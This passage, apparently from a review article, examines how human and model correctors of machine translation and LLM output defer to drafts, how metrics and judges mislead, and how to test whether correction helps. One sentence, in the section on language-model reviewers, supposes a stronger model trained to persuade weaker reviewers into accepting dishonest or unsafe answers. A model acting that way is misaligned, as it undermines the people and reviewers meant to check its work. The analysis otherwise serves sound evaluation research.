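| News, by a person | 0.20 (4) | 0.04 (4) |
| Literary, by machine | 0.29 (2) | 0.30 (6) |
| Literary, by a person | 0.01 (8) | none |

For the news text, students did better when they thought the translator was human. This agrees with the earlier study's result for the machine translation but contradicts its result for the human translation. However, the groups are tiny, and the students guessed who the translator was, so those who guessed "human" may also have differed in skill. The last row is another case of both failures, because the students left most of the original errors in place and introduced almost as much error as they removed.

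Editors may also trust a text because they think someone else has already corrected it. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) included some raw machine output in a review round made up mostly of post-edited translations. Reviewers spent longer on the raw output but changed it less than they changed some of the texts that post-editors had already corrected. This may be because the raw output was good. But if reviewers changed little because they expected corrected text, adding a second checker to a pipeline could help less than its developer hopes, since each checker may rely on the other.

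### Shortage of time

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, recorded 24 professional translators while they post-edited 413 segments of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The translators worked at very different speeds, but their speed had no clear relationship to how much the text improved.

Yamada's students had a week for their assignment and still left about a third of the major errors, so editors miss errors even when they have plenty of time. But the editors in both studies worked at their own pace. A fast professional may just be good at the job, and might still miss far more errors under a tight deadline. Yamada suggests controlling for time in future experiments.

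### Rejecting a score is not the same as finding an error

Editors don't follow every cue they see. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) uses data from a project in which two post-editors produced French versions of about 6,000 English sentences. For each sentence, they saw nine drafts, each with its CometKiwi score and the name of the system that generated it.

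DeepSeek-R1's drafts were the closest to the final text, with a TER of 12.4 compared with 26.1 for the next system. But DeepSeek-R1 came only fifth by average rank on the displayed scores. Marmonier and colleagues conclude that the editors often overrode the scores when choosing a starting draft.

They infer this from the rankings, not from a record of the editors' choices, but it is probably right. DeepSeek's draft scored highest, alone or tied, for only 23.5% of sentences, and its low TER would be hard to explain if the editors had started from it that rarely. However, the editors could see the systems' names, so they may have trusted a well-known model instead of the score.

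Choosing a draft is also easier than finding an error inside one. When nine versions are side by side, a mistranslation in one stands out, and the editor only has to pick the best version. An editor with a single fluent draft must check it against the source to find the mistake. The low TER doesn't show whether these editors were good at finding errors, because it could mean either that DeepSeek's drafts were excellent or that the editors accepted too much of them.

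### When the person is better, and when the AI is

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the AI acted as the generator and the person as the corrector. The table gives Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

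| Combination compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually improved on the AI's output if they were better than the AI, and usually did harm if they were worse. Those who did harm must have overturned too many of the AI's right answers. Deference doesn't explain the harm, because people who accepted everything the AI produced would have done exactly as well as the AI.

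Two tasks from a single study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe make this clearer. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people's final answers scored 4 points lower than the AI's. If they corrected 30% of its errors, they must have overturned about 17% of its right answers. In the bird task, they scored 17 points higher than the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, telling a weaker corrector to be more or less sceptical won't help much, because it lacks a way to tell which outputs to doubt.

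The pattern has persisted with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and summarise newer experiments. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Without that test, a weaker corrector can look useful merely because the AI helped the person.

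Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that divided the task this way in advance. The association is consistent with the argument for giving a weak corrector one kind of error to look for.

These experiments measure post-editing only indirectly, since most involved choosing among fixed options. On those tasks, the 2024 analysis found a loss of 0.27 compared with the better party alone. On tasks that involved creating something, it found a gain of 0.19, but from only 34 results, and the true effect could be zero.

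### Language models that follow the answer under review

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) compared the answers reviewer models gave alone with their reviews of another model's answers to the same questions, a comparison most translation studies lack. On 21,247 questions, the generator was wrong and the reviewer, working alone, was right. The reviewer would have corrected all of these errors if it had kept its own answer.

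Even reviewers stronger than the generator often failed to correct its mistakes. On 18.2% of all questions, the stronger reviewer was right when it answered alone and the generator was wrong. After review, the final answer was wrong on more than half of these (9.8% of all questions) and right on the rest (8.4%).

When a reviewer lost a right answer, it usually adopted the generator's wrong one (in 53.3% of cases with a stronger reviewer and 65.0% with a weaker one). For every 10 points a weaker reviewer scored below the generator, the share it kept of the right answers that only it had fell by 4.6 percentage points.

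Reviewing alone does not make models drop right answers. In a control test, models reviewed their own answers, and the researchers counted how many of the right answers that only the reviewer had were kept.

| Reviewer sees | Maths: right answers kept | Knowledge: right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer | 467 of 468 | 449 of 493 |
| The generator's answer | 306 of 468 | 218 of 493 |

The generator's answer therefore caused most of the losses, much as Mistral's solutions misled Llama 3.2 in Reitich's arithmetic experiment.

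Models can also leave too many of their own errors uncorrected. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in outside input. Models often corrected an error in outside input but missed it in their own output, and this "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's was smaller but still large, at 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could already correct many of these errors.

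Presenting a text as someone else's can therefore help a model notice an error it is able to recognise, but it doesn't stop the model from accepting a plausible wrong answer to a question it would have got right alone.

### What carries over from people to models

Two of the human findings have counterparts in tests of models. Reviewer models that were right on their own go wrong after reading another model's answer, which is better evidence of anchoring than the English–Hindi post-edits. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers were also worse at detecting strong generators' errors, which tend to look correct, much as Yamada's students overlooked a natural-sounding sentence.

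The other two causes apply to models only by analogy. A model does not get tired or hurry to meet a deadline, although a developer can limit how much computation it uses. Its blind spot for its own errors may not involve trust either. *Self-Correction Bench* links this blind spot to training text that contains few examples of writers stopping to correct a mistake. A remedy that works by making people more suspicious may therefore not help a model.

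The model experiments mostly used questions with known answers, so we can only infer that weak reviewers will defer in the same way to a stronger model's dishonest or unsafe answers. The problem could be worse with such answers if training has taught the stronger model to persuade its reviewers.

### Judging before seeing the draft

One remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer answer before seeing the generator's answer. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, this would at least have revealed a disagreement whenever only the reviewer had the right answer. Someone or something would still have to decide which model was right, and when the two disagree, the weaker reviewer will usually be wrong.

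A developer can use the same comparison to choose a reviewer. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), four models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions alone and then reviewed one another's answers, producing 8,000 answers and 24,000 reviews. With such data, a developer can count how many questions each candidate reviewer got right alone but wrong after reading the generator's answer.

Independent judgments can also be pooled. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers combined diagnoses from people and AI systems for more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two made different errors.

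In translation, an editor who had to form a judgment before seeing the draft would have to translate the sentence, which defeats the purpose of post-editing. An untested alternative that would take less work is for the editor to note the numbers, names and negations in the source before reading the draft.

### Hiding or changing the apparent origin

The case for hiding a text's origin from human editors is weak. The professionals in Daems and Macken's study did best when they wrongly believed that a human had produced a machine's text, which supports deceiving editors more than telling them nothing. In Li and Daems's experiment, the largest difference in quality score between students with different beliefs about a text's origin was 0.16, in a comparison with four students per group.

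The case for presenting a draft as outside text is stronger for models. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) does this by having a model review its work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. But the results can vary a lot between runs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), three runs of this method found 56, 37 and 29 known errors, so a developer should repeat the test several times before deciding that a new session helps.

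The wording of the prompt may also matter. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of two LLMs as reviewers of scientific manuscripts, recommends prompts that tell the model to verify the content. It describes them as a low-effort but incomplete solution.

### Planting known errors and marking suspected ones

A developer can measure deference by planting known errors and counting how many remain after editing. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in their drafts, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and missing negations. Some editors saw no highlights, while others saw highlights based on words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed, on the translation system's own uncertainty, or on the error detector XCOMET-XXL. Professionals also counted the major errors left in a sample of 148 segments. The last two columns give the average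 per editor.

| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors edited | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | | | 55 | 39 |
| None | | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| From earlier editors | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| From the system's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| From XCOMET-XXL | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |

With highlights, editors changed 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors, but they still left more than a third unchanged. The uncertainty method marked every planted error and did no better than XCOMET-XXL, which missed many, so highlighting an error is evidently not enough to make an editor change it.

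Some of the improvement may not have come from the highlights. One wrong acronym was not highlighted in either language, yet 58% of the editors with highlights from earlier editors changed it, while none of the six editors without highlights did. The highlights may have made editors more alert in general, or the groups may have differed by chance, since each had only three editors per language.

Italian editors with either kind of automatic highlight left more major errors than those with no highlights, even though they changed more than twice as much text. Bad highlights may have drawn their attention to the wrong words. Dutch editors, by contrast, changed about a third less text when they had highlights. Most editors in both languages said the highlights had not influenced them.

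The evidence for using planted errors to measure deference is therefore stronger than the evidence for using highlights to reduce it. A pipeline can mix outputs with known faults into a corrector's normal work to estimate f, and add outputs known to be good to estimate b. The planted faults have to resemble the generator's real ones, because a corrector that catches every swapped number may still accept a sentence that wrongly says Gil Amelio moved to NeXT.

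## Testing whether the corrected outputs are better

The same corrector can appear to make translations worse on one measure and better on another. Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026), in *INDICQE-APE*, found this with machine translations from English into four Indian languages. They gave three language models between 1,436 and 2,098 drafts per language. Two, sarvam-m and tiny-aya-fire, edited the drafts. The third, sarvam-t, retranslated the source without using the drafts.

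The first number in each cell is TER computed on characters instead of words, against a human post-edit of the draft (lower is better). The second is CometKiwi, which does not use a reference translation (higher is better).

| Language | Drafts that human editors left unchanged | Unedited drafts | sarvam-m | tiny-aya-fire | sarvam-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.5% | 44.5 / 0.769 | 37.6 / 0.819 | 46.7 / 0.782 | 34.4 / 0.829 |
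| Marathi | 12.2% | 26.1 / 0.688 | 36.5 / 0.743 | 36.7 / 0.697 | 42.5 / 0.757 |
| Tamil | 29.1% | 43.4 / 0.757 | 54.5 / 0.826 | 57.0 / 0.771 | 63.0 / 0.841 |
| Malayalam | 30.8% | 31.1 / 0.815 | 44.7 / 0.862 | 37.8 / 0.802 | 49.0 / 0.872 |

The unedited drafts had better TER than every corrector's output in three of the four languages, but the corrected text had better CometKiwi scores than the drafts in eleven of twelve comparisons. In Marathi, the unedited drafts had the best TER and the worst CometKiwi score, and the reverse was true of sarvam-t.

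The CometKiwi comparison is uneven because Kanojia and colleagues scored the unedited drafts on only some of the segments. That could explain tiny-aya-fire's lead of 0.009 in Marathi, but probably not sarvam-t's lead of 0.069. The models also had no training on this kind of correction. A corrector trained on the benchmark's 61,032 examples would probably edit less and get a better TER, as the best entrant did on Marathi drafts in 2022.

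### Why post-edits favour the draft

A post-edit used as a reference favours the draft it was made from, even over a better translation, as in the sentence about the two nurses. If the editor changed nothing, the draft has a TER of 0 and any edit to it makes the score worse.

Editors left about three drafts in ten unchanged in Tamil and Malayalam, but hardly any in Hindi. Hindi was also the only language in which any corrector beat the drafts on TER, and the best corrector there, sarvam-t, had not seen the drafts.

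This bias doesn't show that the corrections were good. In the 2023 contest, for example, TER exaggerated the damage GPT-3.5 did to Marathi drafts, but human judges saw no improvement either.

The bias can also put systems in the wrong order. *StalePO* compares several ways of training a translation model on old post-edits. Training the model to imitate the post-edits raised its BLEU score against them from 37.4 to 45.8, but the share of segments that passed all seven of an LLM judge's quality checks rose by only 1.8 percentage points. The paper's proposed method lowered BLEU to 36.4 and raised the pass rate by 14.9 points. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments from that method and found a gain of 13.8 points. Much of the improvement came from replacing formal Hindi words with the conversational ones the client's style guide required, and the old post-edits still contained the formal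 words.

A developer can avoid favouring the draft by having one group of people post-edit the drafts and another group post-edit the corrected versions. Comparing the number of edits is then fair, because each version is measured against a reference made from it. Bilingual judges can also rate the two versions without knowing which is which. An independent translation is a cheaper reference, but both versions then score worse wherever their wording differs from the translator's.

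The problem will probably become more common. WMT announced that the references for its 2026 evaluation contest would be post-edited machine translations or selections from synthetic ones, rather than translations people wrote from scratch.

### When the same score selects and grades the output

CometKiwi avoids the post-edit bias but has its own faults, which become worse when a pipeline uses it to choose the output. Padmanabhan's winning entry in the 2025 correction task selected each translation with wmt22-cometkiwi-da, the same model Lavie and colleagues used to score the contest.

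The original draft was one of the candidates, so the system's score on a segment could not fall. The average change in score was guaranteed to be positive unless the draft was chosen for every segment, regardless of what a human reader would have thought of the results.

Choosing the candidate with the highest score raises the average score even if all the candidates are equally good. Suppose a draft and one alternative have the same quality, and the scoring model adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to each score. Choosing the higher-scoring one raises the average score by 0.56σ without improving quality. The increase is larger with more candidates.

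The other metrics in the contest offer limited support for the winner. Its score on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference, rose by an average of 0.010, the largest gain of any system. But Icelandic accounts for about 85% of that gain, and the average over the other five languages is only 0.002. The published change in chrF++, which counts the runs of characters and words that a translation shares with the reference, is exactly zero in five languages. That is hard to believe, because the system replaced more than half of the drafts. Without human ratings, the size of the real improvement is unknown.

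In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), WMT's organisers warn that automatic rankings may favour systems that use quality scores to choose among their own outputs. They say human rankings will replace the automatic ones.

*In the Blind* shows that automatic scores can favor translations in the wrong language. The study had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used automatic scores to pick the best version of each. The first selector picked text in the wrong language for 145 documents. Of the 198 translations that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the scoring models rated fluent Russian above correct Kazakh.

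A language check removed these errors, but human judges later found a larger problem that had not appeared in the automatic scores. When the improved selector kept translations by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, its choices were within two points of the strongest competing systems on a 100-point scale, but when it kept translations by an open model specialised in translation, they were 14 to 17 points worse.

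The choice of scoring model matters too. Among translations that people had rated best in an earlier contest, scores from a larger version of CometKiwi had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human ratings, compared with 0.50 for MetricX, a scoring model from Google. Correlations are lower when all the translations are good, but those are the translations that a selector has to choose between.

The selected translations still worked fairly well as references for ranking other systems. On documents that also had a human translation, they reproduced human judges' ranking of 30 systems about as well as the human translation did. The clearest exception was GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of the references. Across all the documents, it ranked first when scored against the selected translations but eighth when scored by human judges.

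### Fluent text that leaves the source

Learned metrics can fail to detect when a translation begins correctly but then adds content that isn't in the source. CoDrift, a test set that Lavie and colleagues describe, measures this weakness. For each source sentence, its developers had a language model write several translations that drift off the subject. They varied the length of the added text and how closely it related to the topic, while keeping it fluent. The set has 3,326 items in three language pairs. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores.

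For example, a drifting translation of *Der Laden ist montags geschlossen* might read "The shop is closed on Mondays, so customers should order their bread on Sunday." The English sounds natural, but the advice about ordering bread isn't in the German.

Correctors sometimes add fluent but unsupported text, as one of Kim and Kim's models did when it expanded a heading into two sentences. A developer who plans to use a learned score can test it by adding such text to good outputs and checking whether the score falls.

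Scoring models can also have the same biases as a corrector. GAMBIT+, another test set in the 2025 contest, contains pairs of translations that differ only in the gender of a worker whose gender the source doesn't specify. Most scoring models gave the masculine version a higher score overall, but often gave the feminine version a higher score for jobs such as nursing and midwifery. A corrector that wrongly changed the word for two male nurses to the feminine *sestry* might therefore get a higher score for it.

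### Measuring the gain per edit

The organisers of the 2025 task wanted to reward improvements that changed little, so they also reported a gain-to-edit ratio:

gain-to-edit ratio = (score after correction − score before) / TER between the two versions.

In Icelandic, the winning system gained 0.037, and its ratio of gain to edits was 0.027. Phrase's error-correction system gained only 0.027 but made less than a third as many edits, so its ratio was 0.063, the best for that language. If the score is sound, we can use the ratio to find a corrector that leaves more of the draft alone.

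However, the ratio is misleading when a corrector makes translations worse. Averaged over all six languages, the same Phrase system lost 0.006 and had a ratio of −0.025. SurreyPAI's fill-in-the-blanks system lost more, 0.011, but had a better ratio, −0.007, because its loss was divided by a much larger number of edits.

The ratio also gives every edit the same weight. Restoring a missing "not" takes one edit and can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a harmless paraphrase can take ten. Reporting the gain and the edit rate separately is clearer, but neither shows how many good outputs the corrector spoiled.

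### LLM judges and win rates

The biases of post-edits and learned scores should also apply to language models' answers, though this is mostly an inference. If people write the reference answers by editing the generator's own answers, similarity to the references will favour the generator. If a pipeline chooses the final answer with a reward model (a model that scores answers during training), a higher reward is poor evidence that the answer improved. Welleck and colleagues' toxicity results have a similar weakness.

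Alignment researchers more often ask an LLM judge which of two answers is better and report a win rate, as Ji and colleagues did for Aligner. A win rate counts a slight improvement and a serious error equally. A corrector that nobody should deploy, because it puts a dangerous dose into 20 of 1,000 medical answers, would still win 900 comparisons and lose only 20 if it made 900 of the other answers slightly clearer.

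*StalePO* gives a real, low-stakes example of a mixed result. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge because that model came from a different family than the one being trained. The table shows the change in the percentage of English–Hindi segments that passed each check.

| Check | LLM judge | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Style | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| Fluency | +16.5 | +37.3 |
| Accuracy | −5.4 | −3.5 |
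| All seven checks | +14.9 | +13.8 |

The judge and the translators agreed that style and fluency had improved while accuracy had declined. Most of the decline came from minor cases of untranslated text, and mistranslations hardly increased, so the new model was probably still better for this client. But a single win rate would have hidden the decline, and accuracy could matter more than style in other uses.

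Length bias may also have inflated some of Aligner's win rates, because LLM judges tend to favour longer answers. Learned translation scores may have the opposite bias. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) reports that CometKiwi scores fell as paragraphs got longer, with a correlation of −0.26. This may be because long paragraphs are harder to translate, but a corrector that changes a text's length could still change its score without changing its quality.

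Judges also differ in strictness. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), three LLMs rated the same 500 Spanish translations from 1 to 5, and GPT-5.4's ratings were about half a point lower than Claude's and Gemini's. The same judge must therefore rate the outputs before and after correction.

A more serious difficulty is that f and b depend on verdicts about individual outputs. In the 2025 contest, LLM judges were among the best at ranking whole translation systems but did worse at ranking translations of a single segment, where three older metrics that compare the output with a reference did best. An average over thousands of outputs can be right even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

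Developers can measure a judge's bias by testing a placebo corrector, which rewords or lengthens answers without fixing anything. If the judge prefers the placebo's answers 60% of the time, a 60% win rate for a real corrector is not evidence that its corrections help. Developers can also ask the judge about a specific fault, since Zouhar and colleagues found that judges agreed far more closely with people when the judges had a rule to check.

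### A worked trial

Suppose a developer takes a random sample of 1,000 outputs and has qualified people judge whether the original and corrected versions of each are acceptable. The judges don't know which version they are reading and apply the same standard to both.

| | Acceptable after | Faulty after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable before | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Faulty before | 15 | 35 | 50 |
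| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The corrector fixed 15 of the 50 faulty outputs, so f = 0.30. It spoiled 40 of the 950 acceptable ones, so b is about 0.042. Break-even accuracy is f/(f + b) = 0.30/0.342, or about 0.88. The generator's accuracy of 0.95 is above this, so correction lowers accuracy, to 0.925.

Chance could have produced some of this difference. The 945 outputs whose verdict stayed the same provide no evidence about whether the corrector fixes more than it spoils, so the test uses only the 55 that changed. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, each change would be like a coin toss, with about 27 or 28 of each expected. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 40 is

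p = 2 × P(X ≤ 15) ≈ 0.001,

where X is the number of heads in 55 tosses of a fair coin. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −3.9 to −1.1 points, so the loss is almost certainly real.

If the developer had judged 1,000 raw outputs and a different 1,000 corrected ones, the same two accuracies would have given a p-value of about 0.02. The paired test is stronger because both versions answer the same requests, so a batch of unusually hard requests can't distort the comparison. The test assumes that the outputs are independent, so if many come from the same document or conversation, the developer should compare whole documents or conversations instead.

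The estimate of f is less certain than the estimate of b because the sample contains only 50 faulty outputs. The 95% intervals are roughly 19% to 44% for f and 3.1% to 5.7% for b. Even with the highest f and lowest b in these ranges, break-even accuracy is only about 93%, below the generator's 95%.

Careless judging can make unchanged outputs seem better or worse. Suppose judges wrongly reject 2% of acceptable outputs, and a corrector returns all 1,000 outputs unchanged. If the judges assess each identical copy separately, the corrector will seem to have spoiled about 19 good outputs and fixed another 19. Judges should therefore assess an unchanged output once and use that verdict for both versions. When the text did change, a second judge should check any reversal of the verdict.

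### Finding enough rare, severe faults

Random sampling works well for measuring common errors but poorly for finding rare ones. If one output in 10,000 has a severe fault, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. A developer would have to examine about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Testing the two rates on separate samples is better. To estimate f, the developer can collect severe faults from incident reports and deliberate attempts to make the generator fail, and can also plant realistic ones. To estimate b, the developer needs a random sample of ordinary outputs. The developer must then weight the results by how often each kind of output occurs in use.

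Suppose the corrector fixes 120 of 200 collected faults and spoils 20 of 2,000 acceptable outputs, so f = 0.6 and b = 0.01. If one in 10,000 ordinary outputs has a severe fault, then over 10,000 outputs the corrector would on average remove 0.6 severe faults and spoil about 100 good outputs. Correction is then worthwhile only if a severe fault is more than about 167 times as bad as a spoiled output.

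This calculation assumes that the corrector never creates a severe fault, which is hard to confirm. Even if none of the 2,000 corrected outputs contains a new one, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 2,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 15 in 10,000. The corrector removes only 0.6 severe faults in 10,000 outputs. To show that it creates fewer than it removes, a developer would need about 50,000 outputs without a new severe fault.

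People can read only the outputs that the corrector changed, because an unchanged output can't contain a new fault. If the corrector changes 5% of the 50,000 outputs, that leaves 2,500. Simple programs can pick out edits to numbers, names and negations for people to check most closely, but people should also read a random sample of the other edits.

Using a quality score to collect the faults is risky. In the 2025 contest, some translations in the wrong language or script reached the human judges because the automatic screening had found no major problem. Kanojia and colleagues found that all nine scoring systems they tested did worse on segments where the human rating and the amount of editing disagreed. People rated some of these translations poorly but hardly edited them, perhaps because a single small error had ruined the meaning.

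For the same reason, a developer can't test a filter using only the faults it caught. That sample would leave out every fault the filter missed, so the filter would appear to catch everything.

### Deploy, filter or leave alone

In the worked trial, correcting every output is justified only if the average repaired fault matters more than about 2.7 times (40/15) as much as the average spoiled output. If the two matter about equally, the developer should not deploy this corrector without a filter.

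A filter could still make the corrector useful, but it would have to flag the 15 outputs that the corrector fixes at more than 2.7 times the rate of the 40 that the corrector spoils. With the filter from the earlier example, which catches 60% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs, the corrector would fix 9 outputs and spoil 2, raising accuracy from 95.0% to 95.7%.

That forecast assumes that the filter and the corrector make unrelated mistakes, so the developer needs to test them together on new outputs. A second sample of 1,000 might be too small, because the expected split of 9 to 2 would give a p-value of 0.065. With 2,000 outputs, the expected split is 18 to 4, which would give a p-value of 0.004. The developer should also choose the filter's threshold before this test, because the threshold that looks best on one sample will usually do worse on the next.

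Correcting every output makes sense when the confidence interval for the gain, with each change weighted by importance, is entirely above zero and the search for new severe faults has found no sign of net harm. Using a filter to choose which outputs to correct makes sense when the gains come from outputs the filter can recognise in advance and a fresh trial confirms the benefit. If the interval includes zero, a larger trial may settle the question, but until then the generator's output should stay unedited.

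## Correcting repeatedly and training on corrected outputs

People often reuse corrected text. Translation software stores finished sentences with their sources in a translation memory and suggests the old translation whenever a similar sentence comes up. Developers also train new translation systems on such pairs. If an editor misses the feminine *sestry* in the sentence about the two male nurses, the next translator may see it as a suggestion that a colleague has already approved, and the next system will have one more example of the error in its training data.

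### What survives editing

Most of the errors left in a post-edited text tend to come from the machine. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with specialists in natural language processing. The specialists corrected 255 of 353 machine errors. Their finished texts still contained 131 errors, including 33 that they had introduced into correct text. The translators corrected 194 of 358 machine errors, and their finished texts contained 190 errors, 26 of them new. The rest were machine errors that the editors had left alone or repaired badly.

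Even a post-edit without errors can carry traces of the draft. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared post-edits with translations that people wrote from scratch. His measures included vocabulary variety, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and a score based on sequences of parts of speech, which is lower when the sentence patterns are closer to those of the source language. The table shows how far post-edits and raw machine output fell below the human translations.

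| Texts | Variety, post-edits | Variety, machine | Sentence patterns, post-edits | Sentence patterns, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English news | −2.1% | −2.9% | −13.8% | −33.7% |
| English–German news | −1.8% | −3.6% | −11.3% | −32.3% |
| Spanish–German news | −1.3% | −5.9% | −8.6% | −20.7% |
| English–German subtitles | −3.9% | −10.9% | −6.3% | −18.7% |
| English–French subtitles | −1.2% | −6.0% | −2.0% | −11.1% |
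| Chinese–English news | −4.8% | −7.0% | −3.3% | −3.1% |

The post-edits nearly always fall between the human translations and the machine output, which suggests that editors remove some features of the machine output and keep others. Better drafts did not always leave fewer of these features in the post-edits. Neural systems had outperformed statistical ones on the subtitles, but post-edits of neural drafts had less varied vocabulary than post-edits of statistical drafts.

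Toral acknowledges that several of these comparisons are uneven. In the first three sets, the human translators worked from Czech originals, while the machines translated German, English or Spanish texts. The subtitle translators were volunteers, while the post-editors were professionals. The Chinese–English set is the fairest comparison of post-edits with human translations, since professionals produced both from the same Chinese originals. It shows the largest loss of variety but only a small difference in sentence patterns.

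Researchers have also disagreed about whether post-edited text is recognisable. Toral cites a 2017 study by Daems, De Clercq and Macken in which neither translation students nor a classifier with 55 features could distinguish post-edits from human translations. Both findings could be right, because a difference of a few percent over hundreds of sentences may be too small to notice in a single text. Less variety is also not always a fault, since technical translations need consistent terms. In another study that Toral cites, readers ranked post-edits above human translations.

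Toral worries that a language could become simpler and more like the source languages if most translations start as machine drafts. Training new systems on post-edits might speed this up, since each system would start from the narrower vocabulary of the one before. He did not test this, but the old post-edits in *StalePO* give a small example of what a new system could learn: overly formal Hindi.

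### Correcting the same output again

A pipeline can also send a corrected output back to the same corrector. If aₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, the one-pass formula gives

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 − b) + (1 − aₜ)f = f + (1 − f − b)aₜ.

Accuracy stops changing when the corrector breaks as many outputs as it fixes. This happens at the break-even accuracy, a* = f/(f + b). Subtracting a* from both sides and repeating the step t times gives

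aₜ − a* = (1 − f − b)ᵗ(a₀ − a*).

With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, each round leaves 60% of the distance to the limit.

| Accuracy at the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.0% | 82.2% | 79.3% | 75% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 66.0% | 69.6% | 75% |

After enough rounds of correction by a weak model, the result no longer depends on how good the original generator was, so the developer loses the advantage of starting with a strong one.

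Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on models revising their own answers. They set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100% by choosing which answers it received, and accuracy always converged to the same final value. The two rates hardly changed from round to round, so one round was enough to predict the next few. With the prompt "Are you sure?", accuracy on GSM8K started above the limit and fell towards it.

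The assumption most likely to fail is that f and b stay constant. Suppose a corrector always repairs the same 30% of faults, always spoils the same 10% of good outputs, and accepts its own versions when it sees them again. Accuracy would drop from 95% to 87% in the first round and stay there. One round of results can't distinguish this corrector from one with constant f and b, which would eventually lower accuracy to 75%.

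The rates can also get worse. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate over successive rounds of refinement, while a majority vote among its independent answers became more accurate. The paper attributes the decline to errors in earlier attempts biasing later ones, which would lower f as the rounds go on.

Other results are mixed. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), gains usually levelled off by the second or third round. On one test set, however, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 66.6% to 68.4%, while a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 51.7% to 48.2%. Training models to refine answers can help. The trained models in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (2025) fixed more answers than they broke at every turn, though the paper still suggests checking accuracy after each round and stopping if it starts to fall.

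Code can deteriorate quickly when each version builds on the last. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), several turns of user change requests reduced the share of working programs by 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano and 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. These models were following new instructions at each turn, so the figures don't measure how often a corrector breaks working code. But a corrector that keeps editing its own edits runs a similar risk. For several attempts, it is safer to start each one from the generator's original output and keep that original as a candidate.

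### Training the generator on corrections

A developer can train the generator on the corrected outputs instead of running a corrector on every output. This saves computation later, but the generator may also learn the corrector's mistakes. If the corrector in the example rewrites every answer from a generator that is 95% accurate, only 87% of the training answers will be acceptable.

Ji and colleagues built Aligner, a small model that rewrites other models' answers. They used the corrected answers to train Alpaca models, which are Llama models already trained to follow instructions. Imitation trained the model to copy the corrected answers, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to favour them over the originals. The scores are wins minus losses against the model before this training, averaged over the two sets of mostly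 harmful prompts.

| Generator | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | Imitation | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca 7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca 7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2 13B | Imitation | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2 13B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2 13B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2 70B | Imitation | +8.2% | +61.6% |

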